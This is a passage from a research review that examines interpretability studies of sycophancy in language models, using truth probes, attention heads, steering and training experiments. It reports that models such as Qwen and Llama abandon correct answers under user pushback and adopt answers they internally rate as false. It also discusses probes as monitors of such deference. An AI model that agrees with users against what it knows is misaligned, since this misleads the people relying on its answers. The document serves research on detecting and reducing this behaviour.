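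The reversal is only partial. A probe that had learned only literal truth would score close to 0 on the factual sets, so this one must also have learned something that doesn't carry over, perhaps how a pretended liar's statements differ from each other. Probes trained on ordinary facts and tested on expectation-inverted lying scored near 0.5, so they tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations consistently. The instruction to pretend may change how the model represents the statements. Ying and colleagues cite work by Long and colleagues in which probes tracked what a model had been told to say when the prompt asked it to deceive.

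An AUROC near 0.5 can also conceal a small but consistent effect. AUROC compares every honest reply with every lie, including replies to different questions. Suppose a probe gives the honest reply in each pair exactly 1 point more than the lie, but its scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(1 / (5√2)) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probe would rank every matched pair correctly and still look almost blind. Ying's pairs share a question and a biography, so they would suit a direct comparison of the two replies in each pair. Such a comparison would show whether the factual probes miss deference completely or detect a small change that differences between questions conceal.

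### Comparing probes by their scores

Ying and colleagues found that the cosine between two probes' weight vectors, a common way to compare probes, can mislead when a value near zero is taken as evidence that the probes read unrelated features, as it sometimes is. In their data, the ordinary cosine was close to zero both for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was almost perfect (0.99), and for sycophancy and definitional truth, where transfer was weak (0.60).

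The trouble is that activations vary much more along some directions than others. Each activation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation in the data lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, yet they count fully towards the ordinary cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction according to how much the test activations vary along it:

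cosΣ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation entry varies and how the entries vary together.

For example, suppose that activations have only two entries, uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 3) and the other has weights (1, −3). The first entry accounts for most of the variation in both probes' scores, and both probes give it the same weight, so their scores tend to vary together. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, which misleadingly suggests that they do nearly opposite things.

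The formula gives the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe's raw score is w · h + b, so the numerator w₁ᵀΣw₂ is the covariance between the two sets of scores, and the two square roots are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the probes rank the test items identically, 0 means that their scores are uncorrelated, and −1 means that they rank the items in opposite order.

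This largely explains why the measure predicts transfer so well. A probe trained on the test domain separates that domain's true and false items almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will separate them too. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five artificial data distributions, the R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was always above 0.95, while that for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.01.

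The correlation depends on the test data, so the same two probes can be similar on one dataset and dissimilar on another. This helps explain why transfer between two datasets can differ by direction. It also limits the measure's use for predicting transfer, because calculating it requires activations from the test domain and a probe trained on labels from that domain, and a researcher with those labels could simply measure the AUROC. The low correlation for sycophancy describes the failure precisely but does not explain why the two probes' scores are unrelated.

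### Before and after post-training

To find out where the failure comes from, Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which haven't gone through post-training, the stage that trains a model to be an assistant. They trained probes on the factual sets but not the ethical one, then tested them on sycophantic lying.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
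| Llama-8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes transferred better in the base models, where their directions were also more similar to those of probes trained on sycophancy. The smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The figures for the chat models are slightly above the 0.55 reported for the main experiment, but this comparison used a different selection of factual sets and stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small.

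Regularisation made a bigger difference for the two pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, where the gap between base and chat versions appeared only with the stronger penalty. The fitted weights depend on the penalty as well as the activations, so this gap may partly reflect how the researchers found the direction. This objection applies less to the Llama result, although that result comes from three related models.

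Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They measured the shift, at least in Llama, but the explanation is a hypothesis. Post-training changes many things at once, so comparing base and chat models can't show that this shift causes sycophancy. The chat model also wasn't very sycophantic on these questions. Llama-70B switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases, and less often when its baseline answer was correct or confident.

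One way to test the hypothesis is to reduce a model's sycophancy and check whether its sycophancy and truth probes become more alike. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, reports that extra training cut sycophancy by 46% to 93% in two models without changing probe transfer. Noël proposes another account in *Belief Without Justification*, in which instruction tuning makes truthfulness and compliance compete within the same weights. He traces sycophancy mainly to a single weight matrix in ten of the eleven models he studied.

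The multiple-choice format doesn't make transfer impossible, because the factual probes still reached 0.74 on the base models' replies to the same kind of question. Post-training may, however, change how a model represents a lettered answer even when no user has given an opinion. And 0.74 is still far below the near-perfect transfer between facts, so post-training could explain only part of the failure.

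### One probe for all the datasets

Training a single probe on all the datasets together restored high performance on each, including both kinds of lying that the factual probes had failed on. Ying and colleagues conclude that the models have a general truth direction, which training on one domain fails to find. They see this direction as one end of a spectrum, with domain-specific directions at the other.

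They looked for both shared and domain-specific truth directions by removing directions one at a time. They trained a probe on all the data, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. After deleting several of these shared directions, they trained probes on single domains and found directions that still worked well on their own domain but were close to chance on most others. In another experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes for other kinds still worked on their own domains and transferred to some domains but no longer to others, so some directions seem to be shared by several kinds of truth but not all.

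However, a direction that works in every setting may not correspond to a general concept of truth. Suppose true and false factual claims differ only along a direction *a*, and sycophantic lies differ from honest replies only along a perpendicular direction *b*. A probe with weights *a* + *b* would separate both sets, even though they had no feature in common. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, suggesting that general directions may be superpositions of specific ones. The success of joint training therefore doesn't show that the model uses one signal for both facts and deference.

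The steering results fit the idea of a superposition. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions with verified answers and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added each direction to Llama-8B's activations at layer 15 and measured the change in the correct answer's lead:

lead = log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

The domain-specific directions raised the lead by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer was originally four times as probable as the wrong one, it would become about 4.2 times as probable with the domain-specific directions and 3.7 times with the general one. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the lead even more than the general one. On questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were larger, about +0.10 for the domain-specific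 directions and −0.11 for the general one.

Most of the helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised that of the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy, and they call the effects modest. Because none of the questions included a user's opinion, the experiment can't show whether any of these directions would stop the model from deferring.

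### Reversals after "Are you sure?"

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* starts from deference instead of truth. It uses TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After the model answers in its own words, the user replies with almost the same "Are you sure?" challenge that Chen and colleagues used. Another language model judges whether each answer, before and after the challenge, is correct. Gemma-3-4B was correct both times on 31% of the questions, went from correct to wrong on 21%, went from wrong to correct on 11%, and was wrong both times on 36%.

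The researchers trained linear probes to tell sycophantic reversals from replies that resist the user's doubt. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Probes on the outputs of the MLPs, which process each token separately, peaked at 97.3% around layer 10. Among the probes on attention heads, only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were highly accurate.

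The near-perfect results may partly reflect differences in wording. In the paper's main example, the reply that defers to the user begins with an apology, while the reply that resists begins "I understand your doubt, but". Accuracy was already high in the early layers, where a probe could identify an apology from the words alone. Baez and colleagues had the same problem with Gemma's replies.

Steering gives better evidence about which signals affect the answer. The researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed those heads' activations away from the sycophancy direction. They also tested this intervention on subsets of MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, without training new probes. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

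| Condition | Gemma: TruthfulQA | Gemma: MMLU | Gemma: ARC | Llama-3.2-3B: TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B: MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Random directions in the heads | 45.1 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| Probe directions in the heads | 34.4 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

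Steering with the probe directions halved Llama's rate of reversals on TruthfulQA, although random directions also lowered it by 9 points. The effects were mostly smaller on the other question sets. For Llama on MMLU, a simple instruction to stay truthful worked about as well as steering. These results show that the steering effect transfers to other question sets. They don't show how accurately a TruthfulQA probe would detect reversals on MMLU or ARC, although the paper describes the probes themselves as transferring effectively.

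High probe accuracy also did not reliably predict where steering would work. Steering the residual stream left Gemma's reversal rate almost unchanged, at 41.2%, even though probes detected sycophancy there almost perfectly. A single steered reply, chosen for illustration, suggests that steering the attention heads did more than remove apologetic language. Asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, Gemma normally apologised and abandoned its correct answer. With the heads steered, it still apologised but repeated the correct answer.

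The researchers also steered Gemma with a truthful direction, which Li and colleagues had developed to make models answer single questions more accurately. It improved the accuracy of both first and second answers but left the reversal rate unchanged. The sycophancy direction reduced reversals with little effect on accuracy. These results, like Ying's experiments, suggest that a direction for factual truth can miss much of what happens when a model defers.

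The low cosine between the truthful and sycophancy probes (−0.22) is weaker evidence than the steering results. An ordinary cosine compares only the probes' weights, and Ying's results show that probes with nearly unrelated weights can still give closely related scores. A direct test would apply the truthful probes to the second answers and measure how well they separate reversals from replies that keep the correct answer.

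Such a test would still not show whether a probe reads truth or deference. When the model's first answer is correct, its final reply is false if it gives in and true if it resists, so a probe could succeed by reading either. The 11% of questions on which Gemma changed a wrong answer to a correct one would separate the two. There the model gives in to the user's doubt and ends up with the truth, so a deference probe should score the reply like a sycophantic reversal, while a truth probe should score it like a correct answer that the model had kept.

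## Do sycophancy and falsehood use the same parts of the network?

The output of probes trained on facts barely changed when Llama-3.3-70B deferred to an expert, which suggests that models represent deference and falsehood differently. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Manav Pandey (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model uses the same attention heads to detect false statements and to respond to mistaken users, so a model that agrees with a mistaken user has still detected the error. He contrasts this with blind agreement, in which the model has learned to please the user and doesn't distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones.

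### Four contrasts

The study covers twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five companies. For each of four tasks, Pandey computed a difference-of-means direction from 200 pairs of prompts, using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

| Direction | First kind of prompt | Second kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user states a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" | The user states the right answer and asks the same |
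| Falsehood | Asks whether a false statement is true or false | Asks the same about a true statement |
| Instructed lying | Tells the model to be dishonest and assert a wrong answer | Tells the model to be honest and answer truthfully |
| Opinion | Agrees with a contested claim, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza | Disagrees with the claim |

The factual prompts use different trivia questions for each task, so two directions can't match just because the same names appear in both sets of prompts. Pandey calls the second direction "lying", although its prompts only ask the model to judge a statement. He says the word refers to a signal that separates true assertions from false ones and doesn't imply intent.

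### Ranking heads by what they write

To find the heads behind each direction, Pandey measured how much each head's contribution to the residual stream changes between the two kinds of prompt:

importance = ‖W(v₁ − v₂)‖

Here v₁ and v₂ are the averages of what the head gathers from other tokens in the first and second kinds of prompt. The matrix *W* turns what the head gathers into the vector the head writes, and the bars denote length.

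He then compared the top *K* heads for each task, where *K* is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Two random lists of this length would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list contains 15, and the sycophancy and falsehood lists share 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranges from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

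The overlap depends partly on whether the tasks require the model to judge correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another task that required this, 13 of the 15 heads still matched, compared with only 5 when the new task did not. The overlap between the heads for sycophancy and instructed lying is less consistent, ranging from 25% to 74% across seven models.

A head's output can change a lot without affecting the answer, so Pandey also ranked heads by activation patching in three small models. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for falsehood had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random lists would share about 0.2 heads in Llama, so the overlap there is still above chance, but most of its influential heads differ between the two tasks.

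Path patching gives stronger evidence in Gemma-2-2B. This method measures how much one head affects the output, either directly or through another head. Across 275 such connections, the effects for sycophancy and falsehood had a correlation of 0.993. In Phi-4, the correlations among sycophancy, falsehood and instructed lying were between 0.988 and 0.995.

### Shared heads and shared directions

The importance score measures how much a head's output changes, but not in which direction. Suppose a head's output changes by (3, 0) in one task and by (0, 3) in another. Its importance is 3 in both, so it could rank near the top of both lists even though the two changes are at right angles. A probe that read only the direction of the first change would not detect the second. The same head can produce different changes because its output depends on the activations at the tokens it attends to, and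 those differ between tasks.

The directions for sycophancy and falsehood partly agree. Pandey compared the two directions in the 20 most important heads of each of six models and found average cosines from 0.43 to 0.81. In five of these models, at least one head had a negative cosine. For the whole residual stream, the cosine ranged from 0.73 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result is only slightly above 0.38, a value that 5% of comparisons on randomly permuted data exceeded.

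Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey thinks a practical monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms, so he presents the shared signal as a research tool.

The opinion direction draws on some of the same heads but is nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14 in every model tested. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads don't write one generic truth direction for every task. Baez and colleagues found that factual and opinion sycophancy have closely aligned directions in Gemma-3-12B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. However, Baez's directions mark whether the model gave in to the user, while Pandey's opinion direction marks which side the prompt takes on a question with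 no correct answer. If Pandey's sycophancy direction represents factual error, we would expect it to have little in common with his opinion direction, because neither side of an opinion question is an error.

### Silencing the shared heads

Setting the output of the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

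The rise in agreement suggests that the heads normally make Gemma more likely to disagree with the user. They attend to much the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, including punctuation and the word "correct" in the user's question. Pandey infers that the activations at those tokens already contain information about whether the claim is correct. The heads would then move that information to the end of the prompt rather than compute it.

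But if Gemma used the same heads to judge isolated statements, silencing them should also have lowered its accuracy on true-or-false questions. It may have other ways to judge these statements, or the heads may matter less for this task than their ranking suggests. Silencing the heads could also have made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" in general, which would increase agreement with mistaken users without necessarily affecting a choice between "true" and "false". To test this, we could measure how strongly Gemma leans towards "yes" with correct and mistaken users, before and after silencing the heads. A general push towards "yes" would raise both measurements and preserve the gap between them, while losing the judgement of whether the user is correct would close the gap.

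The other models don't show one consistent role for these heads. In Qwen3-8B, silencing them lowered agreement with mistaken users by 61 points. Accuracy stayed at 50%, the level expected from guessing on a balanced true-or-false test, so this isn't evidence that the model kept its knowledge. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no reliable effect on agreement. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since the shared heads are only about 1% of all heads in these models and others may compensate.

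### What changes when a model becomes less sycophantic

Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but different post-training. The rate of sycophantic agreement was 39% in Llama-3.1 and 3.5% in Llama-3.3, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement with mistaken users by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1 and 27 points in Llama-3.3. Pandey concludes that alignment training masks the circuit without removing it.

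Two released models can differ in many ways, so he also ran a controlled experiment on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. He used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies. The preferred reply corrected a mistaken user in half of the 1,000 pairs and agreed with a correct user in the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. In a sham version, he kept the prompts but chose the preferred reply at random.

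| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Probe transfer before | Probe transfer after | Probe transfer after sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The last three columns give the AUROC of sycophancy probes on true and false statements. The real training changed the AUROC by less than 0.05 in both cases, the limit Pandey set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The sham results show that the training procedure itself had almost no effect on transfer. Gemma's figures are lower than the earlier 0.83 because this experiment read layer 14 instead of layer 22, so the apparent similarity between sycophancy and falsehood also depends on which layer is read.

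The results don't establish that training masks sycophancy, because a model that stops deferring to mistaken users still has to recognise that they are mistaken. If the shared heads help it do this, they should survive the training even if no dormant mechanism for sycophancy remains. The results also don't establish that post-training makes models sycophantic by moving deference away from other falsehoods. Testing that hypothesis would require a probe for deference, and Pandey's probe doesn't clearly detect deference.

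*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides better evidence on the heads involved in giving in to misleading cues. The study used multiple-choice questions on which a cue, such as a user's suggestion or a false earlier answer attributed to the model, made the model switch to a wrong answer. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output from the same prompt without the cue, and selected heads by whether this reversed the switch. In three of the five models, replacing the outputs of eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across four kinds of cue.

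These heads also seem to predate post-training. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the assistant model, the assistant gave in about as often as before. But the final reinforcement-learning stage of post-training strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, most of the change for suggested answers came through attention in six middle layers. This supports the idea that heads can persist while training changes how a model uses them. However, these heads carry the influence of a cue and do not necessarily signal that the cue is false. They also played only a modest role in sycophancy on free-form answers.

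### A mistaken user or a model that gives in

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found his heads by comparing correct with incorrect opinions, so the heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. The labels support this objection. The user endorses the claim in both kinds of sycophancy prompt. The prompts differ in whether the claim is true and, when the model knows the answer, in whether the claim matches the baseline answer. The label doesn't depend on whether the model gives in, so a prompt with a mistaken user is labeled "sycophantic" even if the model goes on to correct the user.

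Most of the prompts in that group may lead to corrections. If the model agreed with mistaken users 3.5% of the time, as Llama-3.3-70B does, it would agree with about 7 out of 200. An average over all 200 would mostly reflect cases where the model is about to correct the user.

The effect of removing the sycophancy direction also fits Chen's reading. In Gemma-2-27B, removing it raised agreement with mistaken users from 10.5% to 100%. This makes sense if the direction represents that the user is wrong, because without it the model would be less likely to object. If the direction represented a tendency to give in, removing it should have reduced agreement. Removing the falsehood direction from Mistral-7B, however, reduced sycophancy by 14%, so the two directions can't be interchangeable.

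With these labels, the sycophancy and falsehood tasks are nearly the same. Whether the prompt is "Am I correct?" or "Is the following true or false?", the model has to judge whether an answer fits a trivia question. The overlap is therefore less surprising than the word "sycophancy" suggests, but it still bears on the stance confound. The user endorses the claim in every one of these prompts, so a probe that responded only to endorsement couldn't separate them. The activations must contain something else, such as the truth of the claim, its match with the baseline answer or the reply the model is about to give.

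### A coming "yes" or "no"

Pandey's probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. A model that can answer the question correctly will usually reply "no" when the user is wrong and "yes" when the user is right. The true-or-false prompts create the same link between a claim's truth and the model's reply. A direction that predicts whether the model will reject or endorse a claim could therefore work on both tasks without representing truth separately.

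Pandey multiplied the shared direction by the model's output matrix to see which words the direction promotes. In Gemma, one end promotes words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yes", "yep" and "agreed". In Qwen, the two ends promote Chinese words of negation and agreement. Pandey describes the axis as one of rejection and endorsement. We would also see this pattern if the direction encoded the coming reply.

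Suppose a model agrees with every correct user and with 28% of mistaken ones, which is Gemma-2-2B's rate. A probe that detected only whether the model was about to say "no" would score a mistaken user higher than a correct one in 72% of comparisons and tie in the other 28%. Its AUROC would be 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86 without any other information about the claim.

The spoken answer alone probably can't explain the transfer to falsehood, though. If a probe detects only which of two answers the model gives, its AUROC equals the average of the model's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. On a balanced test, such a probe would score 0.69 for Gemma, which is 69% accurate, and 0.50 for Qwen3-8B, which is 50% accurate. Pandey measured 0.83 and 0.85. But a model can lean more towards "false" on false statements and still answer "true" to all of them. A probe could detect the strength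 of this lean, which is harder to distinguish from the model's own judgment of the claim than the spoken answer is.

The near-orthogonal opinion direction doesn't rule out a yes-or-no signal either. Qwen3-8B agreed with all the opinion prompts and Gemma-2-2B with over 90% of them, so the models' upcoming answers could hardly have differed between the two sides of that contrast. Another comparison, by Pandey, suggests that part of the shared signal is more general than factual error. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large dictionary of features. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy shared 41 of its 100 strongest features with falsehood, but also shared 24 with the sentiment of film reviews.

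Changing the question would show whether the probe tracks falsehood or the model's next word. If half of the users asked "Am I wrong?", the correct answer to a false claim in those prompts would be "yes". A probe that tracked falsehood would still rank mistaken users above correct ones, while a probe that tracked the next word would reverse the ranking.

### Why the transfer results disagree

Ying and colleagues found little transfer between factual truth and sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55 in their main experiment. Their study differs from Pandey's in several ways.

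| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the sycophancy label separates | mistaken users from correct users | replies that abandon the baseline answer from replies that keep it |
| Does the model agree with the user? | sometimes | always |
| Where the probe reads | last token of the prompt | average over the reply |
| Form of the answer | a named answer to a trivia question | a letter in a multiple-choice test |
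| Probe type | logistic regression | logistic regression |

Pandey attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of probe, but probe type seems to explain little of it. He argues that a probe trained on the full residual stream also learns features specific to its training task, which makes its weights nearly orthogonal to those of other probes, while a difference of means captures only the component that the tasks share. But the probes behind his own figures of 0.83 to 0.85 use logistic regression on the full residual stream, the kind he says should transfer poorly. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe also failed on Ying's sycophantic lies, and Ying found that probes with nearly orthogonal weights can still transfer well.

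Token position could explain more. At the end of Pandey's prompts, the model has just read a claim and must judge it. Ying's probes average over replies such as "I believe the best answer is (D)", where most words are the same whether the answer is true or false. Averaging could dilute a signal that appears only at the letter. However, a probe trained on the sycophantic replies with the same averaging separated lies from honest replies well, so averaging must preserve the difference in some form. The multiple-choice format may be a greater obstacle.

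The difference in labels probably matters most. Pandey's contrast tests whether a model represents a user's false claim much as it represents any other false statement, while Ying's tests whether the model represents its own reply as false after giving in to the user. A model could register a claim as false while reading it, then represent its reply differently once it had adopted the user's answer, so both results could hold in the same model. Testing both labels on one model, at the same layer and token, would show how much of the difference between the results comes from the labels.

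The difference in labels also helps explain the low overlap in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, where the sycophancy probes detect whether the model gave in when asked "Are you sure?". Pandey instead attributes the low overlap to differences in prompt format, which he says he avoids by using identical templates. His template is the same whether the user is mistaken or correct, but his sycophancy prompts are worded differently from his falsehood prompts.

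Pandey's AUROC of 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B looks like Ying's result, and he treats it as the same kind of failure. But a model this small may not know many of the trivia answers, which would leave little information about truth to transfer.

### Does the model register the error?

To show that models encode an error and agree anyway, we need to find the error signal on the prompts where they agree. A direction averaged over all mistaken users can't show this if the model corrects most of them. This isn't a problem for Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every mistaken user in Pandey's test of agreement. A probe trained on its activations for mistaken and correct users transferred to falsehood with an AUROC of 0.85, so the activations seem to contain information about errors that is missing from its replies. But the model also agreed with every opinion prompt and scored 50% on the true-or-false questions,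 so it may say "yes" in this format whatever the user claims. In that case, there would still be a gap between its activations and its replies, but the gap wouldn't be clear evidence of deference.

Pandey also used the logit lens on prompts in which the user was mistaken, comparing cases where the model resisted with cases where it gave in. At each layer, he measured how strongly the model favoured one answer over its opposite, and took the difference between the two groups' averages. In Gemma-2-2B, this difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the end of the network. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5. Pandey interprets a peak followed by a decline as a sign that the model first settles on the correct answer and then overrides it.

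A difference between the two groups' averages can't establish that sequence. Suppose the resisting group has an average lean of 22 in the middle layers and 11 at the end, while the group that gives in stays at 2 throughout. The difference falls from 20 to 9, much as it did in Gemma, even though the second group's average never changes. To show an override, that average would have to favour the correct answer in earlier layers and the user's answer in later ones.

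In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference is largest at the final layer, where it reaches 1.9. It has no peak in the middle layers, so there is no distinct override there. Pandey suggests that the override is spread across the network in larger models. This is possible, but the same curve could appear if the model moved gradually towards one answer without overriding anything. The logit lens could also have missed an earlier error signal.

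The evidence is strongest that several models carry information at the end of the prompt that separates mistaken from correct users, and that some of this information also separates false from true statements. It is less clear whether the information remains when a model gives in, or whether the model would have used it to correct the user. A direct test would apply a factual probe to Ying's matched pairs at the last token of the prompt.

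## Does a truth probe's reading change when the user speaks?

The studies by Ying and Pandey compare one group of prompts or replies with another. A researcher can also follow one question through a conversation by reading the probe on the model's first answer, sending a user message, and reading the probe again on the next answer. Because the question stays the same, any change in the reading comes from the user's message, the model's new answer or the longer conversation.

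### Frozen probes

In this design, the researcher trains a probe on first answers only and applies it unchanged to later ones. If the researcher retrained it after the user's message, both the probe and the activations would differ, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls for controls that separate these two changes. A frozen probe avoids this problem, but it will miss the truth if the model still represents it along a different direction.

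*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) uses this design on short-answer questions. The probe is a logistic regression trained on the last layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, to predict whether the first answer is correct. Its reading lies between 0 and 1. If the reading for a wrong answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after the user speaks, the change is +0.3.

### What the user does and what the user says

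Tran splits each user message into a speech act and an answer string. The speech act is what the user does, such as asking again, agreeing or saying the model is wrong. The answer string is an answer the message contains, which can be right or wrong. All the messages follow the same first answers, so differences in their effects come from the messages.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. Its first answer was right on 119 and wrong on 81.

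| User's message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and names the right one | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and names a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

The model corrected most of its errors when the user supplied the right answer and very few when the user didn't. Tran found the same with 27 everyday rewordings of the messages. Across models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, naming the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. (This excludes some runs with cut-off answers and other technical problems.)

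Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer string in the user's message, not the speech act. That holds when the user's message corrects the model's errors, but less well when it causes them. Pushback that named no alternative overturned 60% of Qwen's right answers. A wrong answer overturned 65% of them when the user just stated it, but only 25% when the user also said that the model was wrong. The speech act therefore matters, perhaps because an open challenge makes the model check its answer. Chen and colleagues' patching results suggest that doubt without an alternative works largely through different attention heads than a named alternative does.

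Errors that survived one repeated question were hard to remove. Tran asked the 81 questions again up to the fifth turn, which fixed two errors. Neither starting a new chat nor letting the model abstain fixed any. Naming the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. In two preregistered replications covering four models in total, every message without an answer string fixed less than 15% of the errors, the threshold Tran had set in advance.

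### Four measures of confidence

Tran compared the frozen probe with three other estimates of a model's confidence. The first is the confidence the model states in words. The second is likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The third is P(True), the probability that the model chooses "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. The table gives the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B.

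| User's message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Challenges, with a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Challenges, with the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The four measures don't rise and fall together, although they should if they all reflected one underlying belief. They disagreed in other models too, but the exact pattern is specific to this one.

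P(True) gives the clearest sign of agreement without belief. When a wrong suggestion led Qwen to abandon a right answer, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, it must have averaged at least 0.85 before the user spoke and at most 0.15 afterwards. Qwen had adopted the user's answer but usually rated it false when asked directly. Disagreement alone explains little of this fall, because Tran's averages imply a drop of about 0.14 on right answers that Qwen kept under the same challenge.

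After these misleading challenges, asking the model directly, with P(True), also distinguished right from wrong answers better than reading its activations with the frozen probe. P(True)'s AUROC went from 0.85 to 0.86, while the probe's fell from 0.85 to 0.65 on questions left out of its training.

### Higher readings on answers that stay wrong

The probe's average reading rose by 0.38 on Qwen's answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again. It rose by 0.64 on wrong answers that Qwen corrected after the user supplied the right one, and fell by about 0.35 on right answers that Qwen abandoned after the user suggested a wrong one. We would expect the last two changes from a truth probe, but not the first, because a wrong answer doesn't become truer when the model repeats it. Tran therefore interprets the reading as a sign of persistence, meaning that it follows the answer the model keeps.

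These figures come from questions the probe was trained on, which favours this pattern. The probe has thousands of weights and was trained on at most 200 answers, so it can fit those answers almost perfectly, and its AUROC on them was 1.000. Wrong first answers then have readings close to 0, so almost any change in the activations will raise those readings. This may explain why readings on persistent errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

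Tran then retrained the probes on data that excluded the test questions. The table shows the average change on answers that stayed wrong.

| Model | After the user asks again | After the user agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |

The rise persists in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2-7B, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Mistral-7B and Phi-4 show a fall instead, so the result does not hold in four of the six models. The probes still work on first answers in every model, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.85.

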